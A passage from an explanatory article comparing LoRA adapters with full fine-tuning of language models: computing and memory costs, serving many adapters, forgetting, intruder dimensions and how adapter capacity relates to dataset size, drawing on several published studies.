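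### Computing

Thinking Machines estimated the saving in computing by counting multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication and one addition. Take a square weight matrix W with N rows and N columns, an input x for one token, and the error signal g that arrives at the output during the backward pass. Full fine-tuning does three large multiplications:

- Wx, the layer's output in the forward pass, takes N² multiply-adds.
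- Wᵀg, the error signal for the layer before, takes N².
- gxᵀ, the gradient for W, takes N².

The total is 3N². LoRA skips the gradient for W because W is frozen. It still needs Wx to make a prediction, and it still needs Wᵀg because adapters in earlier layers have to receive an error signal. The thin matrices A and B have Nr entries each at rank r, and each of them goes through all three steps, which adds 3Nr + 3Nr. The LoRA total is therefore

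2N² + 6Nr

For N = 4,096 and r = 16, the numbers are

full fine-tuning: 3 × 4,096² = 50,331,648

LoRA: 2 × 4,096² + 6 × 4,096 × 16 = 33,947,648

LoRA trains 128 times fewer numbers than the full matrix holds, but it still needs 67.4% of the operations that training the full matrix takes. A smaller adapter would save almost no further arithmetic, because the 2N² term doesn't depend on the rank. A larger adapter saves less. Rank 256 needs 79% of the operations, and the saving disappears at a rank of about 683, where 6r equals N.

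When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 with adapters, they trained about 10,000 times fewer parameters than full fine-tuning requires. Training speed rose by only about a third, from 32.5 to 43.1 tokens per second on each V100 chip, which cut the time per token by about 25%.

Two things make the theoretical saving smaller than a third. First, attention compares tokens with one another, and those comparisons take the same amount of computation whether or not the weights are frozen. Thinking Machines leaves them out of its count and notes that they could be significant for long texts. Second, checkpointing that reruns the whole forward pass adds another N² to both totals, so LoRA then needs about three quarters of the operations instead of two thirds.

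### Why the clock can disagree

The number of operations is an unreliable guide to running time on a graphics chip, because the chip can do arithmetic much faster than it can fetch numbers from memory. Multiplying by a large matrix uses each fetched number many times, which keeps the chip busy. Multiplying by LoRA's thin matrix A at rank 16 involves only about 16 operations for each byte fetched, whereas by Zhu and colleagues' figures an H100 needs about 295 operations per byte before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed.

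Zhu and colleagues timed a layer (N = 4,096) with and without LoRA. The adapter slowed the forward pass by about 40% and the backward pass by 36%. Rank 16 and rank 32 gave nearly the same result, which suggests that the extra arithmetic did not cause the slowdown. Traffic to and from the chip's memory rose by a factor of 2.64. Nearly a third of the forward time went on steps such as scaling the adapter's output and adding it to the layer's, which involve little arithmetic but read and write large arrays.

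These slowdowns are relative to a frozen layer, but they are big enough to cancel LoRA's speed advantage over full fine-tuning. Suppose each of the three large multiplications takes one unit of time. Full fine-tuning then takes three units per layer, and a frozen layer takes two. Applying the measured slowdowns to those two units gives about 3.2. This rough estimate ignores the time that full fine-tuning spends updating billions of weights and passing their gradients between chips, which may partly explain why LoRA was clearly faster on GPT-3.

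On a smaller scale, LoRA is sometimes slower than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) tested both on one A100 chip, with four sequences of 512 or 1,024 tokens at a time, and some of LoRA's forward and backward passes took longer. Outside text generation, training over 80% fewer parameters in the motion-sensor study cut training time by only about 10%. *ST-LoRA* (2026), which used LoRA for dividing up agricultural images, concludes that the method saves parameters and storage but doesn't clearly save training time.

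Better software can recover some of this loss. Zhu and colleagues combined several of the small steps so that the chip reads and writes the long lists less often, which made their LoRA layers 1.27 times as fast on average. That would reduce the 3.2 units to about 2.5. They also trained several adapters at once on a single copy of the base model, which reduces the time the chips sit idle. Together, the two changes made training 1.47 times as fast on average as with a standard system.

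### When the best adapter run is longer

The amount of computing a training run needs also depends on how many times it goes through the data. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a hidden rule, such as joining coloured segments into a stack, and asks for the result of applying the rule to a new grid. An answer counts only if the whole grid is right. After an extensive search for good settings, they compared each model's best full fine-tuning run with its best LoRA run.

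| Model | Method | Correct grids | Passes through the data | Minutes per pass | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Full | 53.9% | 20 | 53 | 70.3 |
| | LoRA | 54.4% | 25 | 53 | 89.1 |
| Qwen1.5 mixture of experts, 14.3 billion | Full | 32.6% | 5 | 372 | 62.0 |
| | LoRA | 32.9% | 5 | 319 | 53.1 |
| T5Gemma, about 2 billion | Full | 21.1% | 30 | 14 | 28.2 |
| | LoRA | 10.8% | 10 | 27 | 18.1 |

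(GPU hours count one hour on an H200 chip as two on an H100.)

For Qwen3, LoRA reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning but used 27% more GPU hours. A pass through the data took almost exactly as long with either method, but the best LoRA run needed five more passes. For the mixture-of-experts model, LoRA took about 14% less time with no loss of accuracy. For T5Gemma, LoRA took more than a third less time but solved only half as many puzzles, and each pass took nearly twice as long.

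Nishat and colleagues didn't repeat the runs with different random starting points, so accuracy differences of half a point or less can't be distinguished from chance. They also used small models, where LoRA's fixed overheads matter more. Still, a saving per step doesn't guarantee a saving overall, so a fair comparison has to include the whole run.

### Where the adapters sit

Two adapters of the same size can take quite different amounts of computing and memory to train, depending on where they are in the model. The backward pass starts at the output and can stop at the adapted layer nearest the input, because nothing before that layer is being trained. The program doesn't have to store activations for those earlier layers either. Adapting only layers near the output therefore takes less computing and memory than adapting layers near the input, which requires a backward pass through nearly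 the whole model.

In *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared adapters of identical size placed at different layers of GPT-2 Medium. Adapting a few layers near the output took 30–34% less time and used about 56% less peak memory than adapting the same number near the input.

Xu and colleagues then adapted only five of the roughly three dozen layers in Qwen3 8B. With LoRA on every layer, the forward and backward passes each take roughly one unit of work. If only the last five layers are adapted, the backward pass covers about a seventh of the model, so the total falls from 2 units to about 1.14 and training should be about 75% faster. They measured speed-ups of 55–75% across four sets of maths and commonsense questions, but scores fell by 10–17% compared with adapting every layer. Adapting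 five layers near the input gave smaller speed-ups, 32–45%, but better scores, from 11% lower to 8% higher than with every layer adapted.

Adapting only a few layers doesn't always work this well. With LoRA on every layer, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved 39% of a set of simple maths word problems, but it solved at most 11% with any of the five-layer choices that Xu and colleagues tried. On a harder set, it solved 20% with LoRA on every layer and at most 9% with five. Anyone who wants to save computing this way needs to test it on their own model and task.

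### Storage

Of memory, computing and storage, only storage falls nearly in proportion to the number of trained parameters. Hu and colleagues' rank-4 adapter for GPT-3's query and value matrices took 35 MB, while a fully fine-tuned copy took 350 GB. An adapter still needs the base model to run, so it saves no disk space for someone who wants only one version. It saves space when many versions share the same base model. A hundred adapters and their base model take about 354 GB in total, while a hundred full copies would take 35 TB.

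A rank-16 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 44 million parameters and takes up 88 MB in 16-bit form. Fully fine-tuned models for ten customers would fill 160 GB, while one shared base model and ten adapters need less than 17 GB. At 100 megabits per second, an adapter downloads in about 7 seconds, compared with about 21 minutes for a full model.

### Serving many adapters at once

A company with thousands of customised models has to run them as well as store them. If each adapter is merged into its own copy of the base model, requests to different copies can't share a batch. Swapping adapters in and out of a single copy makes all the other customers wait.

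*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) keeps the adapters separate. Its server puts requests for different adapters into the same batch and multiplies the whole batch by the frozen matrix W. It then computes each request's small LoRA correction from that request's own A and B, and adds it to the result. Multiplying by W takes by far the most computation, so sharing that step saves more than the corrections add.

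The adapters stay in the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper and usually larger than the memory on a graphics chip. The server copies only the adapters for the current batch to the chip. While that batch runs, the server checks the queue and starts fetching the adapters for the next one.

A server constantly adds and removes adapters of different ranks and the stored keys and values of each request, which could leave gaps in the chip's memory that are too small to use. Sheng and colleagues avoided this by dividing the memory into pages that each hold one vector the size of the model's hidden dimension. A rank-8 matrix takes eight pages, the keys for a 100-token text take 100 pages in each layer, and both can use any free page.

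On one 80 GB A100 with a 7-billion-parameter Llama and rank-8 adapters, the server's throughput fell by about 5%, from 8.05 requests per second with five adapters to 7.61 with 2,000. In most tests, throughput stopped falling at around 100 adapters, because the number of requests that fit in a batch limits how many adapters it can use. Serving separate merged copies of the model achieved 2.04 requests per second with five copies and ran out of memory at 100. Two thousand merged copies would have taken about 28 terabytes.

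Most of these requests were artificial, although a test based on real chatbot traffic showed a similar pattern. Merging was still faster when Sheng and colleagues served only one adapter, but slower when they served more than two. How much unmerged adapters slow a model also depends heavily on the software. Xu and colleagues cite another study in which unmerged LoRA slowed a model by up to 54%.

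## What does an adapted language model fail to learn, and what does it forget?

Early papers on adapters reported almost no loss of accuracy. In 2019, Houlsby and colleagues tested their bottleneck adapters on GLUE, a set of English tests such as judging whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. BERT-Large averaged 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning. On 17 other classification tasks, a smaller BERT averaged 73.3% with adapters and 73.7% with full fine-tuning.

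Two years later, LoRA appeared to do slightly better than full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues reported that RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 on GLUE with LoRA and 86.4 with full fine-tuning. That lead comes entirely from RTE, the smallest of the eight tests, where LoRA scored 86.6 and full fine-tuning 78.7. Without RTE, LoRA averages 87.3 and full fine-tuning 87.4. The full fine-tuning scores also came from earlier publications, so the runs may have differed in other ways. LoRA's average was 0.1 points higher on one larger model and 0.2 points higher on another.

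Results on GPT-3 were similar. With 4.7 million trained parameters, LoRA scored 73.4% at writing database queries and full fine-tuning scored 73.8%, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs. LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning at judging whether one sentence follows from another (91.7% against 89.5%) and at summarising chat conversations.

Most of these tasks suited the method. They required the model to choose one of two or three labels or write a short text in a fixed form, and the material was mostly ordinary English, which the base model had already been trained on extensively. Many of the GLUE scores were also above 90, which left little room for one method to beat another. These results are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a model has to learn something new.

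### Code and mathematics

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tried harder material. They trained Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model that was weak at programming and mathematics, on two kinds of data in each field. For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python code from public repositories or web pages containing mathematics. For instruction fine-tuning, they used either 73 million tokens of programming questions with answers or 103 million tokens of maths problems with worked solutions.

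They put LoRA on all seven matrices in every layer, at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and tuned the learning rate for each method. They also trained separate models for different lengths of time to see whether a slower method eventually caught up. HumanEval, the programming test, has 164 problems, and an answer counts only if the program passes every check. GSM8K, the maths test, has 1,319 school-level word problems.

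| Training data | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code, 20 billion tokens | 16.2% | 19.6% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Raw mathematics, 20 billion tokens | 15.8% | 16.3% | 20.2% | 29.3% |
| Code instructions, 4 passes | 35.8% | 41.7% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Maths instructions, 4 passes | 58.0% | 62.4% | 62.5% | 64.2% |

(The rows on code give HumanEval scores, and the rows on mathematics give GSM8K scores.)

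When trained on raw text, LoRA did worse than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the gap generally widened as training went on. The best LoRA model needed all 20 billion tokens of code to reach 22.4%, while full fine-tuning had reached 21.8% after 4 billion. On raw mathematics, the rank-16 model learned nothing measurable, scoring 16.2% after 250 million tokens and 15.8% after 20 billion. One likely reason is that a small adapter has too little capacity to store what a model can learn from billions of tokens.

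Part of the gap on code may come from the choice of learning rate. The final runs on raw code used the same rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, although on instruction data LoRA did best with about ten times the rate that full fine-tuning needed. The learning rate probably isn't the only cause, because on raw mathematics LoRA's rate was four times that of full fine-tuning and the gap was even larger.

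Rank made the biggest difference on code instructions. Rank 256 reached 49.8% after four passes, 14 points higher than rank 16, a common choice in practice. Full fine-tuning peaked at 49.7% after eight passes, which is a tie with rank 256 on a test of 164 problems. But when Biderman and colleagues sampled less predictable tokens from the models, full fine-tuning was ahead of rank 256 unless each model had dozens of tries at a problem.

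The ranks scored closer together on maths instructions. Rank 256 peaked at 63.4% after eight passes, while full fine-tuning reached 64.1% after two passes and peaked at 64.2% after four. Biderman and colleagues suggest that low ranks work better for maths than for code because English word problems are more like the pretraining data.

Training on a broader mixture of about 326,000 examples, including conversations, science questions, mathematics and code, is nearer to how many people use LoRA, and it gave results much closer to the early claims of parity. Even at rank 16, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on conversation quality as judged by GPT-4, although that test has only 80 questions. On GSM8K, the best rank-256 model scored 33.5% and the best fully fine-tuned model 32.4%, but rank 16 never got above 28%. The LoRA models generally needed about four passes through the data to reach their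 best results, while full fine-tuning needed two.

Biderman and colleagues recommend LoRA for instruction fine-tuning and advise against it for continued pretraining. Their results seem to support this advice, but they tested only one model, which has 7 billion parameters.

The same experiment would be less informative on newer base models, because they already score much higher before fine-tuning. Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, trained six kinds of adapter on 20,000 coding examples. Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.2% on a stricter version of HumanEval before this training and between 51.0% and 52.6% after it. When fine-tuning adds so little, a test can't show which method learns more. Harder material can still reveal a difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning, as Nishat and colleagues' grid puzzles did for T5Gemma.

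### Forgetting and the trade-off

Training on a narrow subject can damage unrelated abilities. Biderman and colleagues measured this by averaging each model's scores on three multiple-choice tests, which cover everyday situations, ambiguous pronouns and school science. Guessing would score about 33%, and the models that had changed least scored around 65%.

After 20 billion tokens of raw code, full fine-tuning scored 54.5% on these general tests and rank-256 LoRA scored 61.7%. Code instructions caused more forgetting. After 16 passes through them, full fine-tuning scored 41.4%, not far above guessing, while the rank-64 and rank-256 adapters scored about 51%. After training on mathematics, full fine-tuning and rank-256 LoRA differed little, scoring 61.8% and 61.6% after 20 billion raw tokens, and 55.9% and 56.7% after 16 passes through the instructions. The raw maths pages caused the least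 forgetting of the four datasets, perhaps because they are mostly English sentences.

A model may keep a high general score only because training barely changed it. Biderman and colleagues therefore plotted each model's score in its new field against its general score. With longer training, a model moves along a curve on this plot, learning more and usually forgetting more. A higher rank has much the same effect. One method offers a better trade-off than another if it forgets less for the same amount learned. These pairs of models from the study have roughly similar scores in the new field.

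| Training data | Model | New field | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw code | LoRA, rank 256, 20 billion tokens | 22.4% | 61.7% |
| | Full, 4 billion tokens | 21.8% | 59.9% |
| Code instructions | LoRA, rank 256, 4 passes | 49.8% | 63.1% |
| | Full, 8 passes | 49.7% | 44.6% |
| Raw mathematics | LoRA, rank 256, 16 billion tokens | 20.3% | 62.0% |
| | Full, 4 billion tokens | 22.4% | 62.9% |
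| Maths instructions | LoRA, rank 256, 4 passes | 62.5% | 59.9% |
| | Full, 2 passes | 64.1% | 59.9% |

LoRA had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting on code, and its advantage was very large on code instructions. For mathematics, full fine-tuning learned somewhat more and forgot no more, and it needed less training in three of the four pairs. On raw text, full fine-tuning also reached scores that no LoRA model did, so the two methods' forgetting can't be compared at those scores. On these grounds, there is little reason to choose LoRA for the highest possible mathematics score, but good reason to choose it for a coding assistant that can still do other things.

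Two standard ways of restraining full fine-tuning did not reproduce LoRA's advantage on code instructions. Biderman and colleagues tried weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights a little, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention computation during training. With either one, the model learned and forgot about as much as it did with ordinary full fine-tuning.

LoRA can still forget a lot, even though it tends to forget less than full fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA improved on the new task but became substantially worse in the original domain. Penalising weight changes according to an estimate of how much they matter for the original domain recovered about 4 percentage points of the lost performance.

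### Fewer different answers

Fine-tuning can also narrow the range of answers a model gives. Biderman and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each HumanEval problem and counted how many were distinct. The fully fine-tuned model produced fewer distinct programs than the base model, both correct and incorrect, and the LoRA model fell in between.

The count is crude, since two programs that differ only in a variable's name count as different. But variety is useful when a user can generate many programs and keep one that works. In the same study, the differences between the fine-tuned models shrank once each had more than about 16 tries per problem, as one would expect if more of the fully fine-tuned model's tries were repeats.

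### What happens to the weight matrices

Test scores don't explain why the two methods behave differently. For that, researchers have looked at the weight matrices themselves, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. It rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece of a matrix's singular value decomposition takes the input's component along a direction v, multiplies it by a strength σ, and produces an output in a direction u. The directions u and v are called singular vectors, and the strengths are called singular values. The v directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the u directions. The pieces are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest, so the first few are the operations the matrix performs most strongly.

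A LoRA update of rank r has at most r rank-one components. To see how many full fine-tuning uses, Biderman and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and counted the components needed to account for 90% of the variance in the difference. One 4,096 by 4,096 query matrix needed more than 1,500. Even at the earliest checkpoint, after training on 250 million tokens of code, changes across the model had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than those typical of LoRA. The rank rose with further training and was higher in the feed-forward matrices than in attention.

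This is evidence against the idea that full fine-tuning naturally makes low-rank changes, at least in continued pretraining, the only setting where Biderman and colleagues measured it, but it isn't evidence that the task needs a high rank. They point out that adding small random noise to a matrix also produces a high-rank change, and that a good low-rank solution might exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't usually find it. On code instructions, rank 256 was enough to match full fine-tuning.

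### Intruder dimensions

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) examined whether the strongest components of a weight matrix, its leading singular vectors, stay the same after fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning they mostly do, and each closely matches a vector from the original matrix, with a similar strength. After LoRA, most of the leading vectors still have a match, but some are new and resemble nothing in the original. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions.

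They measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are all the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a chosen threshold. They usually checked the ten strongest vectors in each matrix and repeated the count for many values of ε.

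A vector can be unlike each of the original vectors even though together they cover all possible directions. This isn't so in three dimensions, where even a vector that leans equally towards three perpendicular axes has a cosine of 0.58 with each. In 4,096 dimensions, the equivalent cosine is only 1/64, or about 0.016. An intruder can therefore be a mixture of many original directions, combined for the new task and given a strength that few of the original ones had.

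Shuttleworth and colleagues studied the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman's team had trained, and also trained RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks. LoRA models had intruder dimensions at ranks up to at least 256, while fully fine-tuned models almost never did. At rank 2,048, the one LoRA model trained on mathematics had none and looked much like a fully fine-tuned one. Higher learning rates produced more intruders, and so did leaving α fixed at 8 instead of raising it with the rank.

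Models with more intruders also tended to forget more. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on a sample of pretraining text was 0.97, where 1 means that the two always rise together. For the Llama models it was 0.59. The number of intruders had no significant relation to accuracy on the new task.

A correlation could arise because both quantities grow with the amount of training, so Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the intruders directly. In finished LoRA models, they multiplied the strength of the strongest intruder in each matrix by a factor λ, without retraining. The table gives some of the results for λ = 0.5, which halves the intruder's strength.

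| Model and training task | Rank | Change in accuracy on the task | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, matching duplicate questions | 8 | −0.6% | −45.0% |
| RoBERTa, judging whether a sentence follows | 1 | −2.7% | −13.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, maths instructions | 16 | −6.6% | −40.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, maths instructions | 256 | +1.8% | −25.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, code instructions | 64 | −3.3% | −8.3% |

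When Shuttleworth and colleagues instead scaled down a neighbouring original vector of similar strength, forgetting got worse, which is good evidence that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting. Across all the models they tested, halving the strongest intruders removed between 8% and 45% of the forgetting. They describe the loss of task accuracy as minimal, which is true of many of their models but not of the rank-16 maths model. For that model, a gentler setting of λ = 0.7 still removed 28% of the forgetting and reduced task accuracy by 2.7%.

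### Does this contradict "LoRA forgets less"?

Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning after training on a single task. Their RoBERTa models reached about the same accuracy on the new task with either method. This strengthens the earlier finding, because it means LoRA's lower forgetting was not just a result of having learned less.

Intruders explain why some LoRA models forget more than others, but not why LoRA and full fine-tuning differ, since full fine-tuning produces almost no intruders and still tends to forget more. Presumably full fine-tuning causes forgetting through a very large number of small changes. LoRA makes fewer changes, but some can be strong enough to interfere with what the model already does. At high learning rates, this interference made LoRA forget more than full fine-tuning, with no gain in accuracy.

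Later studies have found intruders in other models. *VeFA* (2025) found them in RoBERTa-large on every GLUE task it examined, and noted that the number of intruders in a layer doesn't reliably indicate how much of the update they carry. In the most thorough replication, *The Intruder Threshold*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained rank-256 adapters on several newer models with the same recipe. The share of adapted matrices with an intruder was 0% in OLMo-2, between 8% and 17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 91% in Mistral-7B. Full fine-tuning on the same data produced intruders in 0.5% of Qwen's matrices and none of Llama's.

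Xie and Alanwar also worked out when an intruder should appear. They multiplied each trained update by a factor s and predicted that the first intruder would appear at

s* = θ / (γσ₁)

where σ₁ is the largest singular value of BA, γ is LoRA's usual scaling α/r, and θ is a threshold calculated from the singular values of the original matrix alone. If s* is below 1, the adapter should already have an intruder at its normal strength. The formula came within a factor of two of the measured value for 82% of nearly 10,000 matrices. That sounds more impressive than it is, since guessing the adapter's median value every time does as well, though only someone who has already run the measurements knows the median. The formula's ability to tell matrices with intruders from those without is better evidence. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average.

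The threshold offers a simple explanation for why full fine-tuning avoids this effect. Full fine-tuning spread its changes over roughly 350 to 390 directions per matrix, and the strongest typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. LoRA put a comparable amount of change into at most r directions, so each one was stronger.

The differences between models affected how much they forgot. The Mistral adapter roughly doubled the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) on Wikipedia text, from about 5 to nearly 10. It also lowered the model's score on the test of everyday situations by 9 points. Halving the learning rate cut the share of matrices past the threshold from 91% to 27% and limited the rise in perplexity to 1.1, while the maths score was at least as good. The same change made almost no difference to Qwen, which had hardly forgotten anything at the original rate.

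The 2026 comparison by Li and colleagues didn't include full fine-tuning, but it supports the idea that forgetting is concentrated in the strongest parts of a matrix. Of its six adapter designs, plain LoRA most consistently did the least damage to the prediction of general text. The researchers then restored the strongest, middle or weakest group of original singular vectors in the fine-tuned matrices, one group at a time. For every design, restoring the strongest group reduced forgetting the most.

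The effect of that repair on the learned skill depended on the base model. For LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B, restoring the strongest group lowered maths accuracy by about 1 percentage point. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered accuracy by 27 points, because much of what the model had learned was in the same place as the damage. Anyone who wants to remove the forgetting from a finished adapter and keep the skill would have to check that the two are separable in their model.

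### Several tasks in a row

The disagreement over forgetting is sharper when one model learns a series of tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging the LoRA update into the weights after each task and starting a new adapter for the next. They later retrained only the final classification layer for each earlier task and measured how well the model still performed it. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at low ranks. Intruder dimensions accumulated in the merged weights with each new task.

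*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports almost the opposite. On a RoBERTa model of the same size, forgetting was 1.7% with rank-8 LoRA and 24.2% with full fine-tuning. But the LoRA model's final average accuracy was only 59.3%, compared with 64.8% for the fully fine-tuned model. Since LoRA's scores dropped so little, they can't have been much above 60% to begin with. LoRA seems to have avoided forgetting partly by not learning the tasks very well.

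The paper's experiments with BERT show the same pattern. Full fine-tuning with a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks forgot 15.5% but finished at 67.0%. LoRA forgot 0.6% and finished at 59.5%, though the runs used different random starting points.

The two studies also differed in which parts of the model they adapted. The 2026 experiment applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices, while Shuttleworth and colleagues adapted all the linear layers inside the model, so training on each new task could disrupt more of what the model had learned from earlier ones. Either difference could account for much of the disagreement. Both studies used small classification models from 2019 or earlier, and neither shows what would happen to a current generator that a company updates every few months.

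Keeping the adapters separate instead of merging them avoids the problem. Houlsby and colleagues observed in 2019 that a system with a frozen base model and a separate adapter for each task has perfect memory of its earlier tasks, because training a new adapter changes nothing that the old ones use. Shuttleworth and colleagues also recommend keeping adapters separate. The drawbacks are that a task can't benefit from what the model learned on the others, and that each request has to be routed to the right adapter.

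## When is an adapter large enough to match full fine-tuning?

Keeping adapters separate protects what a model has already learned, but an adapter can still be too small to learn the new task. In earlier comparisons, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning on a broad mixture of instructions but far worse on billions of tokens of raw text. In *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines tried to explain the difference.

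The company has a commercial interest in the answer because its first product, Tinker, launched the same week, is a service for training LoRA adapters. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, said the post had given LoRA training legitimacy. Independent tests therefore matter, and other groups have since run quite a few.

### Ranks from 1 to 512

Thinking Machines trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two supervised datasets, Tulu 3 for instruction following and part of OpenThoughts3 for worked reasoning. Each run made a single pass through the data. The researchers varied the LoRA rank from 1 to 512 and tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and for full fine-tuning, since LoRA needs a rate about ten times higher.

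The comparison used log loss, the usual training loss for text. Log loss is much less noisy than a score on a few hundred test problems, but a model with a lower loss isn't necessarily more useful.

At high ranks, LoRA's loss fell along nearly the same curve as that of full fine-tuning. At lower ranks, the loss followed that curve at first and then fell more slowly, and the slowdown came soonest at the lowest ranks. The loss still kept falling, so an adapter doesn't reach its capacity all at once. The match was less exact on a 1-billion-parameter model, where high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other.

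Thinking Machines concluded from these runs that an adapter can match full fine-tuning only if it covers all the layers, especially the feed-forward ones, and has enough trainable parameters to hold the information in the training data.

### Why the feed-forward matrices matter

Hu and colleagues originally adapted only the attention matrices, which also makes the adapter smaller. To separate the effects of placement and size, Thinking Machines used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to compare a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices (0.25 billion trained parameters) with a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices (0.24 billion). The feed-forward adapter learned clearly better, and adding attention adapters to it didn't help further. They found the same with a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model. Biderman and colleagues had already found that most of LoRA's gains on code instructions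 came from the feed-forward matrices.

Thinking Machines offers a possible explanation. When fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, the more similar two tokens' gradients are, the more training on one affects the prediction of the other. The feed-forward matrices contribute most to that similarity because they have the most entries. An adapter on every layer therefore starts out learning in much the same way as full fine-tuning, while an attention-only adapter does not.

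*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) also provides direct evidence that feed-forward adapters store more. Tan, Du and Feng trained adapters to memorise sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704, and knowledge of language does not help to predict it. If the adapted model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, training must have stored the other 404.

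On a model with 2.2 million parameters, feed-forward adapters stored 3.06 bits per trained parameter, and attention adapters of about the same size stored 2.03. The gap was wider on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, where feed-forward adapters stored 2.27 bits and attention adapters stored 0.53. Tan and colleagues point out that a feed-forward adapter changes a token's vector directly, while an attention adapter can act only through averages over earlier tokens.

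### Large batches

Even an adapter that meets both conditions can perform worse than full fine-tuning if each update uses too many examples. Thinking Machines tested this on 10,000 examples from the reasoning dataset. With batches of 32, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning was small and shrank during training. With larger batches, the gap persisted and grew with the batch size.

Raising the rank did not reduce the penalty with large batches, so too few trained parameters can't be the cause. Thinking Machines suspects that the adapter's form is the cause. Training the product BA seems to make large batches less effective than training W directly does. The penalty may not matter much in practice, because adapters and full fine-tuning both reached their lowest loss with small batches. It matters more to someone who wants large batches to spread a run over many chips.

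### Counting bits

The second condition requires some way of comparing an adapter's size with the information in a dataset. Thinking Machines counts both in bits.

For the adapter, it uses a figure of 2 bits per trained number from Allen-Zhu and Li, who measured how many synthetic facts a language model could store. Their experiments didn't involve adapters, but measurements by Tan and colleagues suggest the figure is about right for them. On the tiny model, a rank-16 adapter on all layers stored 3.4 bits per number, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Rank-1 adapters stored 2.4 bits per number on the tiny model and between 2.0 and 2.5 on two Qwen2.5 models. Prompt tuning stored only 0.19 bits per number.

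Compression gives an estimate of how much information the training data contains. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, a compression program can store that token in −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes 3. Adding these up over the first pass through a dataset, when every example is still new, gives an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise it. Thinking Machines estimates that this is typically about 1 bit per token for language-model training data. Learning something useful from the data should take fewer bits, because a model doesn't have to memorise the exact wording of every example.

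Neither Thinking Machines nor Biderman's team applied this estimate to the 2024 experiments on code, but the calculation is simple. Raising the adapter's rank by one on all seven matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers adds about 2.5 million trained parameters. The code instructions contain 73 million tokens, or about 73 million bits, and the raw code contains 20 billion tokens, or about 20 billion bits.

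| Rank | Trained numbers | Capacity at 2 bits each | Compared with the code instructions | Compared with the raw code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 million | 80 million bits | 1.1 times | 0.4% |
| 64 | 160 million | 320 million bits | 4.4 times | 1.6% |
| 256 | 640 million | 1.3 billion bits | 17.5 times | 6.4% |

The estimate fits the results on raw code. No adapter could have held more than a small fraction of the data, and all of them fell behind full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues report that a clear ordering by rank appeared after the first billion tokens. By then, the adapters of ranks 16 and 64 would both have reached capacity.

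It also works fairly well for the maths instructions, which contain 103 million tokens. A rank-16 adapter has slightly too little capacity for them, while a rank-64 adapter has about three times the capacity needed. Only the rank-64 adapter came close to full fine-tuning.

The estimate fails on the code instructions, though. Rank 16 should have been just large enough and rank 64 more than large enough, but only rank 256 matched full fine-tuning. Repeated passes through the data don't explain the failure, because they add no new information.

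Part of the reason may be that adapters approach the limit of 2 bits per number only after very long training. Tan and colleagues' adapters stored 14–34% less after 16,000 steps than after 256,000. But that difference is too small to explain why rank 64 fell short with more than four times the capacity it seemed to need. Evidently, enough capacity doesn't guarantee that an adapter will learn to use it well.

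### Supervised tests by other groups

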